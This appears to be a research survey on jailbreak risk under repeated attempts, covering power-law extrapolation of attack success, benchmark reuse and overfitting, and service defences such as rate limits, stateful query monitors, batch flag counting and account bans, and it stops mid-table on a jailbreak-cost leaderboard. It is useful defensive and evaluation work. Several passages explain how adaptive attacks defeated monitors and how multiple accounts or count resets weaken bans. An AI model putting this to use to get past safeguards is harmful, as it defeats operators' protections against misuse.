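As N grows, the second bracket approaches N^(−α). For large N, then,

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This is a power law for the share of requests on which every attempt has failed. It agrees with Hughes and colleagues' formula when the success rate is near 100%, because −log(ASR) is then close to 1 − ASR. Their exponent b corresponds to α, and their coefficient a to the ratio of gamma functions.

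Feng and colleagues use an α of 0.4 and a β of 4 in their simulations, which gives an average single-try success rate of 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The ratio of gamma functions is about 1.69, and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158, so roughly 27% of requests should survive 100 tries. The exact formula gives 26%. The table compares this case with two others that have the same single-try rate.

| Tries per request | Every request at 9.1% | α = 0.4, β = 4 | α = 0.1, β = 1 |
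|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 40% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 89% | 52% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 96% | 62% |

These three systems would score the same on a test with one try per request. After 1,000 tries, the first would have answered nearly every harmful request and the third only about half. The third has the same single-try average because a few requests succeed nearly every time and many almost never do, so it isn't better in every respect.

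In the model, requests that have already failed N times have an average chance of α/(α + β + N) of succeeding on the next try, so the remaining requests get harder as N grows. In the middle case, this chance falls from 9.1% at the start to about 0.4% after 100 failed tries and 0.04% after 1,000. Each halving of the share of requests that have not yet succeeded takes about 5.7 times as many total tries, however many the attacker has already made. Getting 95% of requests to succeed at least once takes about 6,600 tries per request, whereas 32 would be enough if every request had a 9.1% chance on each try.

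### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

To use the formula, a tester has to estimate α and β. The tester submits each request n times, counts the successes, and chooses the α and β that make those counts most probable. This method correctly accounts for requests with no successes. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 tries has an 82% chance of failing every time in 100 tries, but only a 14% chance of failing every time in 1,000. A tester who calculated its success rate directly from 100 failed tries would get zero and predict that it would never succeed.

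Feng and colleagues then use the measured success rate at n tries as a fixed point, or anchor, and let α determine how the curve continues:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example with an α of 0.4, 26.4% of requests still haven't succeeded after 100 tries. Going to 1,000 tries multiplies this share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, which leaves 10.5% and gives a predicted success rate of 89.5%. The exact formula gives 89.4%. Anchoring the prediction to the 100-try figure removes β from the calculation and corrects some of the error when real success rates don't quite follow a Beta distribution.

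They tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. For each combination, they collected 10,000 tries per request to establish the true curve, then drew 100 tries per request at random and used them to predict ASR@1000. The anchored estimates were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that assumed each request's true success rate equalled its observed rate. In one combination, the true figure was 92.6%, the anchored estimate was 89.4% and the baseline estimate was 77.2%.

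The anchored method's largest error was about 6 points, and its errors, like those of Hughes and colleagues, were more often underestimates. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The predictions remained fairly accurate in the other three, so the method does not seem to depend on a perfect fit. All of this evidence comes from one set of requests, two models that are no longer current, and predictions over a tenfold range. It gives developers much less support for extrapolating from 100 tries to a million.

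The method can also run in reverse and predict how many tries an attack needs to reach a given success rate. For 95%, and with 200 tries per request to learn from, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197 in three combinations where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer might find such a figure easier to interpret than a percentage, because it can be compared directly with the number of queries that a service allows. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α means risk grows quickly and few tries are needed. Their formula implies the opposite at large N, since the surviving share shrinks faster when α is larger.)

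Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already estimated the same kind of distribution in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They explain why fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales can go wrong. Testers calculate all the points from the same set of tries, so an unlucky sample distorts many of them together. The points also differ in precision, which an ordinary fit ignores. Finally, a power law may appear only at large N, in which case a line through the early points has the wrong slope.

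The two groups give different advice on how to allocate a limited number of tries. Kazdan and colleagues concentrate them on the requests that have proved hardest so far, because the lowest success rates determine the curve at large numbers of tries. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of α was most accurate with about 10 tries on each of 1,000 requests. Adding requests improves the estimate more than adding tries per request, at least until the tester runs out of distinct requests. A tester could combine the two approaches by trying many requests a few times and then returning to those that had not yet succeeded.

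Both methods assume that a request's success rate stays fixed across attempts, which excludes an adaptive querier who uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve, even for attackers who learn nothing. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the exponent drifts as N grows, while Halder and colleagues derive exponential growth when even the safest request keeps some minimum failure rate.

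The curve may also level off. The Beta model implies that every request succeeds eventually, but a filter might block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a share π of requests that can never succeed, so the success rate approaches 1 − π, or 80% if π is 20%. π is hard to estimate from a short test because a request that succeeds once in 100,000 tries will almost always look unbreakable after 100.

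### When the ranking of attacks reverses

Success rates on a single try may not show which attack will succeed more often over repeated tries. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that made random changes to the text and one that used a language model trained to write attacks. The trained attack had the higher success rate on one try, but the random attack had overtaken it by the 15th try.

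The Beta distributions fitted to the two attacks suggest why. For the trained attack, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44, so most requests would succeed either very often or hardly ever. For the random attack, α was 0.37 and β was 2.14, so fewer requests succeeded often but more had a moderate chance. The first three rows below apply the exact formula to these values, and the last row gives the measured results.

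| Tries per request | Trained attack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fitted) | 27% | 15% |
| 15 (fitted) | 52% | 56% |
| 100 (fitted) | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 75% | 93% |

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal against Llama 3.1 8B. An attack that used a second language model to plan its attempts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five tries, compared with 43.5% for random variation. Within 100 tries, random variation was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. One of these attacks was adaptive, so curves can also cross when an attack doesn't fit the Beta model.

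These reversals affect how developers choose defences. Suppose a developer has time to fix only one of the two weaknesses in the table. The trained attack looks worse on single-try scores, and fixing it would make sense if the service cut off users after a few refusals. If users can make hundreds of tries, the random attack is the greater threat. Similarly, a model with a lower single-try failure rate than another can still be easier to break over many tries, and the published score doesn't show this.

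A poorly matched comparison can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack led another by 32 percentage points on a small model called Vicuna, then trailed it by 50 after the experimenters changed both the number of answers allowed and the way one of the attacks searched. Because both settings changed, the experiment cannot show how much of the swing came from the number of answers.

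### Reporting a curve

A published curve is only useful if readers know what counts as an attempt. He and colleagues count every answer the target model generates as one call, including answers generated together in a batch. They prefer this to measuring the attacker's computation because every attack has to query the model, while outsiders can't know how much computation a commercial model uses. They report the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within one call, two calls and so on up to a limit. Measuring this curve doesn't require assuming that attempts are independent or that the success rate is constant. Those assumptions matter only when someone extends the curve beyond the data.

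*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers choose the numbers of tries before the test and report results for all of them, so that they can't pick whichever number makes a model or a defence look best. It also warns against treating the curve as a property of the model alone, since a different attack or judge would produce another curve. Feng and colleagues make the same point about α and β, which may change if the tester uses another set of requests. A developer therefore needs to measure several curves, and even the steepest gives only a lower limit on what a better attack could achieve.

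Judges need careful checking because their errors accumulate over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. A request that the model always handles safely then has a 63% chance of being counted as broken within 100 tries, and a nearly 100% chance within 1,000. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a judge that only looked for standard refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as broken after 100 unmodified tries, although some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

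Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by having people review every answer that the automatic judge had marked as harmful. This removed the false successes but introduced a smaller error in the other direction. The program stopped trying a request as soon as the judge marked an answer as harmful, so if a reviewer later rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken even though further tries might have succeeded. For this reason, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N, as if the models had reached a limit. To avoid this false plateau, testers would have to resume trying a request whenever a reviewer rejects an answer.

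## The view that reused tests mostly stay reliable

Developers make repeated attempts too, when they score successive versions of a model on the same held-out test set and keep the best. The best score is partly luck, because a model that happens to suit the test's particular examples will outscore an equally good one. Developers who keep choosing by score will drift towards such models. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set.

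In theory, reusing a test can quickly ruin it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard estimates for k models and n test examples. The largest error in any score is on the order of √(log k / n) if the developer fixes all the models in advance, but it can reach the order of √(k/n) if the developer chooses each model based on earlier scores. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is about 2.6 percentage points for models fixed in advance and 32 for models chosen adaptively. But researchers who have checked heavily used tests have found nothing close to a 32-point error.

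### New test sets for old models

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two test sets that researchers had used for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from and matched the original test set's mix of subjects. Students had labelled the original images, and two of the researchers took on that role for the new ones. For ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, they took 10,000 pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals. At least ten paid workers judged whether each picture showed its category. The researchers then chose pictures so that the share of workers who accepted them matched the share for the original images.

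Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
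| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance accounts for only about one point of these drops. The rest must come from overfitting to the old images or from differences between the old and new images. The models kept almost the same order on the new tests, and the better ones tended to lose less. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting were the main cause, recent models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most time to tune against the old test.

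Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the images in two tests could differ. They assembled three ImageNet tests from the same pool of Flickr pictures, all correctly labelled, and varied only how readily the workers had accepted the pictures. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original acceptance rates, 3.2 points lower on a set with a higher minimum rate, and 2.1 points higher on the pictures with the highest rates. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found that matching the acceptance rates had introduced a statistical bias. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

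Overfitting could still have escaped notice if reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the order of the models would not have changed. Recht and colleagues point out that ruling this out would probably take a new test set drawn from exactly the same source as the old one.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, routinely creates such pairs of test sets, usually by splitting the test data at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score after each submission, but Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end. Since the two parts are equally hard on average, a model that has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private one, even if every other model has overfitted just as much.

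*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by accuracy, the average gap was within two points, and the public score was too low about as often as it was too high. The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions, and the two scores stayed close even among the top tenth. In another of the four busiest, the top submissions' public scores were about one point too high.

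Five of the 34 had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The other four had very little test data: one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, one had a public test of 90 examples, and two had private tests of 209 and 100 examples. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst. This seems reasonable, but it means the reassuring result applies only to large tests. They suggest using at least 10,000 examples as protection, far more than the 520 in the AdvBench safety test.

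A finer analysis did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those they saw. In most of the four busiest accuracy competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first, the pattern overfitting would produce. The effect was too small to change the competitions' overall conclusions.

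### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a scoring rule for competitions that may also explain why ordinary reuse does so little harm. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, η (eta).
2. For each submission, the organiser measures the error rate on the hidden test data.
3. If this is lower than the best published error rate by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best. The first submission always counts as an improvement.
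4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best again.

Here is a short run with a margin of one percentage point.

| Submission | Measured error (hidden) | Must be below | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | – | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 18% | 18% |
| 6 | 19.9% | 17% | 18% |

The fourth submission scored half a point higher than the third, but the competitor cannot tell that it did. The gain may have been luck, and a competitor who built on it would have started to fit the test data.

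With a margin of one point, the published error rate can fall only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Everything the competitor learns from the test therefore fits into a short description: which submissions brought an improvement, and what score the organiser published each time. Each possible description leads a given competitor to one next model, so there are limited numbers of models that the competitor could ever submit. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to all of them. After t submissions, the probability that the published best differs from the true best error rate by more than ε + η is at most

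exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4t/η) + 1)

Here ε is a permitted error in the score, not the privacy measure. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so it has little effect on the test set size required. With ε and η both set to 5 points, the organiser needs about 50,500 test examples to cover 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence, and about 81,000 to cover a million. If the organiser published exact scores and a competitor exploited them fully, the same thousandfold increase in submissions would require a test set a thousand times larger. The guarantee is loose, allowing a total error of 10 points, but it weakens very slowly as submissions increase. With the best choice of η, the error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error below the order of √(log k / n).

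The Ladder does this by giving up accurate scores for most submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a follow-up, explains that under standard assumptions no efficient method can give even roughly valid answers to more than about n² adaptive queries. Tracking only the best model avoids this limit. The protection also depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a required test size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

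Competitors seem to lose little under the Ladder rule. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version that sets its margin from the noise in the scores. The rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences.

Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers already follow the Ladder without meaning to. A developer who asks only whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best, and ignores smaller differences, learns no more than the Ladder would reveal. This is plausible, but the replications do not test it, because they show the results of developers' choices and not how developers used the scores. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) observes that people have long answered the pessimistic theory by saying that ordinary analysts are not adversaries, but that defining what makes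 them safer has proved hard.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and colleagues suggest that reused tests stay reliable because models make similar mistakes, an explanation that does not depend on developers' restraint. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of images correctly and the same 4.7% incorrectly.

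This similarity reduces the number of chances to get a lucky score. The union bound counts each model as a separate chance, but models that make the same mistakes score too high or too low together, so a thousand identical models have only one chance between them. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images and models with average accuracy, the union bound guarantees with 95% probability that about 257,000 models fixed in advance will all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the assumption, which is only roughly true, that some images are easy for every model and the models err independently on the rest.

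Even 100 million may not be enough for an adaptive developer, because the guarantee has to cover every model the developer might build in response to any series of scores. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can help here too, if the possible models are similar enough. In an automated search that used earlier results to choose new CIFAR-10 models, they found an average similarity of about 97.5%.

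Similarity between models also helps explain why rankings are more stable than scores. If two models of about equal accuracy differ in correctness on 15% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.4 points. The standard error would be about 0.6 points if they differed on 38%, as independent models would.

### Replications with language models

Most of this evidence came from image classifiers and competitions before 2020, but two studies from 2026 included language tasks. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tests and three tests from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data.

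Tuning on the test set raised scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks and by less than 0.2 on CIFAR-10. In 35 of 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When every model was tuned this way, the top model never changed, and only two pairs of nearly equal models swapped places. Reuse thus inflated scores slightly and roughly uniformly, a possibility that Recht and colleagues could not rule out. But when one model was tuned on the test set and the others were not, 18 of the 40 models changed rank, so a developer who reuses the test can gain an unfair lead over one who does not. Random search is also only weakly adaptive, since it does not use earlier scores to choose the next settings.

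Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied more adaptive developers, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus that used their validation scores to decide what to try next. The agents developed models for eight tasks, including language modelling and sentiment classification, for up to several hundred rounds per task. Scores on hidden data stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

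Bertran and colleagues then replaced the scores with a stricter version of the Ladder, which revealed only whether each model beat the previous best. The agents' models did as well as before on hidden data, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, validation and hidden scores differed by at most 1.9 points. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation by showing that an agent can make progress without precise scores, but it does not show that agents ignore precise scores when they have them.

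In another test, a fresh agent received the training data and a description of the successful strategy, at most 32 tokens long, but had no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original result or beat it. Such a short description can hold few details about particular test examples, so most of the progress must have come from choices that work well in general.

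### What the evidence leaves open

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, defends benchmarks mainly as a way to rank models, and the replications support that use. But a safety guarantee states how often a system fails, so a reliable ranking is not enough. The best CIFAR-10 model kept its first place on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original test set to 4.5%. A developer who had promised an error rate below 2% would have broken that promise without any overfitting, because the new images were slightly different.

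Most of the evidence also concerns tests that report a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the Ladder's protection can weaken when a test reports results on many criteria, as safety tests often do. The evidence also mostly concerns developers who were trying to build good models. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score no matter what, the agents overfitted badly.

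The reassuring studies mostly used test answers that were not in the models' training data. Language models are trained on huge collections of public text, which may include the tests themselves. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites results in which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the published physics questions in SciEval, a science test, but only 26% of newly generated ones. The new questions may also have been harder, so leakage need not explain the whole difference. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 96.2% on the knowledge test MMLU after training designed to cheat, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the public leaderboard. If both the public and private parts of a test had leaked, comparing scores on the two parts would not expose the leak, because both scores would rise together. Limiting the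 number of submissions would not help either, because the model would have learned the answers in training, before its first attempt.

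## The view that limits on users can preserve a guarantee

A company that runs its model as a service controls who may send queries and how fast. It can slow users down, close accounts after suspicious activity, or reserve some models for approved customers. Supporters of such limits argue that developers do not have to make every answer safe if they can stop an attacker early enough. An attack that usually needs 1,000 tries is a much smaller threat if the service closes the account after 50.

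### How a ban can cap the risk

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of getting a harmful answer and a separate probability f of raising a flag, and the service closes the account at the mth flag. Attempts that do neither change nothing. Of the attempts that do one or the other, a share f/(f + p) are flags, so the attacker collects m flags without a single success with probability [f/(f + p)]^m. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer before the ban is therefore

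1 − [f/(f + p)]^m

If p is 0.1%, f is 10% and the service closes accounts at the tenth flag, this chance is 9.5%. Without a ban, it would be 63% after 1,000 attempts and above 99.99% after 10,000. The formula does not include the number of queries, so a ban can keep the risk from one account steady however many queries its owner wants to send. The risk depends on how often attempts succeed compared with how often they raise flags.

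Closing accounts at the first flag would lower the chance to about 1%, but it would also shut out many innocent users. Someone who could open 100 accounts one after another would still be almost certain to succeed, so the protection depends on linkage, the service's ability to tell that several accounts belong to one person.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Much of the early research on catching such users concerned image classifiers. An attacker tries to alter a picture so slightly that a person would see no change but the classifier mislabels it. Attackers who cannot see inside the classifier often have to send thousands of near-copies to find one that works. A long run of near-copies is unusual, even though each picture may look harmless on its own.

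*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for these runs with a stateful monitor, which judges each query together with earlier ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to queries from all accounts. Both systems store past queries, measure how similar a new query is to them, and act when the similarity crosses a threshold.

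| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Recent queries from the same account | Fingerprints of queries from all accounts, cleared every day or two |
| Similarity measure | Average distance to the most similar stored pictures | Number of matching parts in two fingerprints |
| Threshold | Flags 0.1% of ordinary pictures | Flags any query with more than a set number of matches |
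| Action | Ban the account | Reject the query |

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to place similar-looking pictures close together, so that a small rotation would not hide a near-copy. They suggest sometimes delaying the ban by a random number of queries, to make it harder for the attacker to tell which query triggered it. Blacklight instead converts parts of each picture into short codes that are hard to turn back into the picture. Near-copies share many of these codes, and Blacklight can quickly find matches among millions of stored queries.

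The two groups also measure success differently. Chen and colleagues count how many accounts an attacker loses before succeeding, because they assume each new account requires something, such as a fee or a valid phone number. Blacklight's designers assume that attackers have plenty of accounts and share their progress between them, so they count how many of the attack queries the system catches. In their tests, Blacklight caught most attacks within two to six queries and flagged over 90% of the queries in all but one kind of attack. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded. Against the older system, which flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, 78–100% of attacks succeeded if the attacker kept going after each ban.

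The older system still has some use despite these figures. It clears an account's store after each detection, so it was unlikely to flag most queries. If it flagged 2% of a 10,000-query attack and the attacker had to replace the account after each flag, the attacker would need 200 new accounts. At $5 each, they would cost $1,000, which might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one. If accounts were free, replacing them would be no obstacle.

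Neither system can detect someone who prepares an altered picture on a similar model and sends it only once. Stateful monitoring therefore has to work alongside defences that check each query on its own.

### Detection, false alarms and sequences

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that adaptive attackers later defeated defences of this kind, with success rates of 99% or more. Researchers responded by studying the limits of detection and designing monitors that analyse longer sequences of queries.

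Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that a lower false-alarm rate, the share of harmless queries that a monitor flags, also lowers the ceiling on detection. In the one-dimensional case of their simplest model, a picture is a single number. The monitor rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query rounded to the same value. If the attacker's queries vary around the original with a standard deviation of β, then

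detection rate ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(1/(2β))] × (1 − false-alarm rate)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is 95% when β is 0.25 and 38% when β is 1. Accepting false alarms on 10% of harmless queries raises the second figure only to 44%. In this model, the similarity of the attacker's queries matters much more than the operator's tolerance for false alarms.

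These ceilings apply to single queries, but a monitor gets many chances to catch an attack. If detections are independent, a monitor that reached the 38% ceiling would miss ten attack queries in a row less than 1% of the time. A service that bans users can therefore use a weaker detector than a service that only rejects queries. Hooda and colleagues also proved a ceiling for more general similarity measures and tested two existing systems, including Blacklight, mostly on samples of a million pictures. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary ones.

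They also cite model stealing, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. One stateful defence forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to steal a single model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues looked for a pattern in the whole sequence of queries instead of comparing queries in pairs. Their system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, forming a network of queries. An attacker's queries tend to form a large, organised cluster because each round builds on the last, while ordinary queries form small, random groups. A quick statistical check clears most harmless queries, and a neural network examines the shape of the remaining clusters.

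The system reduced the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack to about 4%, compared with 78% against Blacklight, while flagging 0.04% of harmless queries. However, the adaptive attacks in the test came from research on earlier monitors, so an attacker who had studied the new system might do better.

Text is harder to monitor than pictures because a person can ask for the same information in many different words, while an altered picture must stay close to the original. A monitor would probably flag the thousands of superficial variations that Hughes and colleagues submitted, but it might also flag a legitimate company whose software sends the same instructions with every request. Blacklight's designers left language to future work.

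### The case for monitoring in batches

A service can also count how often its filters flag each user, which links queries without measuring how similar they are. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had got past deployed filters but raised many flags in the process. AISI recommended monitoring queries in batches.

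Suppose a filter flags 1% of ordinary queries and 10% of an attacker's. It is unreliable on any single query, since it misses nine attacks in ten. The service also reviews accounts in batches of 200 queries and closes any account with at least ten flags in a batch. The table shows the results if flags are independent.

| Type of user | Share of queries flagged | Expected flags in 200 queries | Chance of a ban |
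|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1% | 2 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Security researcher | 5% | 10 | 55% |
| Attacker | 10% | 20 | 99.6% |

The service now catches nearly every attacker and bans very few ordinary users, although the filter itself has not improved. At large volumes, even rare false alarms can add up. The researcher is harder to handle, because a batch rule cannot easily distinguish someone whose honest work often touches on dangerous subjects from someone with bad intentions. A service might review such accounts by hand or offer researchers a separate form of access.

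Batches also need a time limit or a maximum size. An ordinary user with a 1% flag rate will reach ten flags after about 1,000 queries, so a service that never resets its count will eventually ban long-term ordinary users. But if the service resets the count with each batch, a patient attacker gets a new allowance each time. Blacklight has a similar weakness because it clears its store every day or two. The 9.5% ceiling in the earlier example applies to a whole account only if the count is never reset.

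Batch review can also help when harm comes from combining permissible answers, as in the cyber tests by Trajectory Labs. A reviewer who sees all the requests together might recognise their purpose. Counting flags would not be enough in these cases, because individually permissible requests may raise none.

### What language-model services do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish limits on the use of their APIs. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as of December 2026, its limits are meant to mitigate misuse and manage capacity. They apply to whole organisations, and new organisations may start with lower limits as a precaution against fraud and abuse. The lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, and caps spending at $500 a month.

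OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists preventing abuse, ensuring fair access and managing server load as reasons for its limits. The lowest paid tier requires $5 in total credit purchases and allows 5,000 requests a minute for the Astra models. OpenAI's example of abuse is flooding the service with requests to disrupt it, so it is an inference that the limits are also meant to slow jailbreak searches.

OpenAI sets its limits per organisation and project, so many people using an app built on the API may share one limit. OpenAI therefore advises app developers to cap each user's requests per day, week or month, and to cut off or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap. It has to rely on developers for this because all of an app's requests may appear to come from one customer.

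Less public detail is available about account bans. UK AISI notes that OpenAI would probably ban a standard account after repeated flags, but doesn't say how many. Neither company's rate-limit documentation describes identity checks. Requiring a payment card or minimum purchase may serve as a weak check by making extra accounts more expensive, though this too is an inference.

Restricted access is better documented. According to Anthropic's November announcement, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Applying gives the security researcher in the table above an alternative to being flagged repeatedly, but the guarantee then depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses its customers.

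Developers can also limit how long a successful attack keeps working by quickly finding and fixing the weakness it exploits. Some use bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have broadly welcomed efforts to crowdsource this work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report it.

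Not every developer fixes publicly known jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Turning attempts into time

A rate limit determines how long a given number of attempts will take, but it does not change the chance that an attempt succeeds. With a limit of 100 a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days on one account. Someone with 100 accounts can send 10,000 a day and finish the same 1,000 in 2.4 hours. The last column of the table shows one account at Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Fable 5.2. If each answer is 500 tokens, the output limit allows about 200 answers a minute, although the request limit would permit 4,000.

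| Attempts | 100 a day, one account | 100 a day, 100 accounts | 200 a minute, one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 2.4 hours | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 1 day | 50 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 27 years | 100 days | 3.5 days |

(The figures for 100 accounts assume that the allowance refills steadily. If each account could use its full day's allowance at once, 100 accounts could send ten attempts each and finish the first 1,000 almost immediately.)

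The published limits would therefore do little to stop a search of 10,000 attempts. The spending cap might do more, since it would act as a monthly query budget. At 5 cents per attempt, an account with a $500 cap would have to stop after 10,000 attempts until the next month. Companies set these limits for customers who send large amounts of legitimate traffic, and a limit of 100 requests a day would make an API useless to most of them.

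Slowing an attacker is most useful if the developer acts in the meantime. Suppose a developer updates its safeguards every week and each update makes the attacker start again. At a limit of 100 attempts a day, one account gets only 700 attempts against each version. If the updates don't undo the attacker's progress, the limit only delays the attack.

AISI has also measured protection by the time its own experts need to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. Computer Weekly describes a similar rise, from minutes to several hours, for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI's experts still broke every system they tested. Several hours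 of expert work may discourage an amateur, but it is a modest effort for a determined group, which can then reuse the jailbreak until the developer fixes it.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used money instead of time. In July 2026, the team at FAR.AI assembled 1,500 attacks from known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an experienced tester's help. They ran the attacks on four companies' flagship models, using 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five areas.

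To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it in any area where it failed on more than half. They tested each attack in its remaining areas in a second round of 24 requests per area and a final round of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
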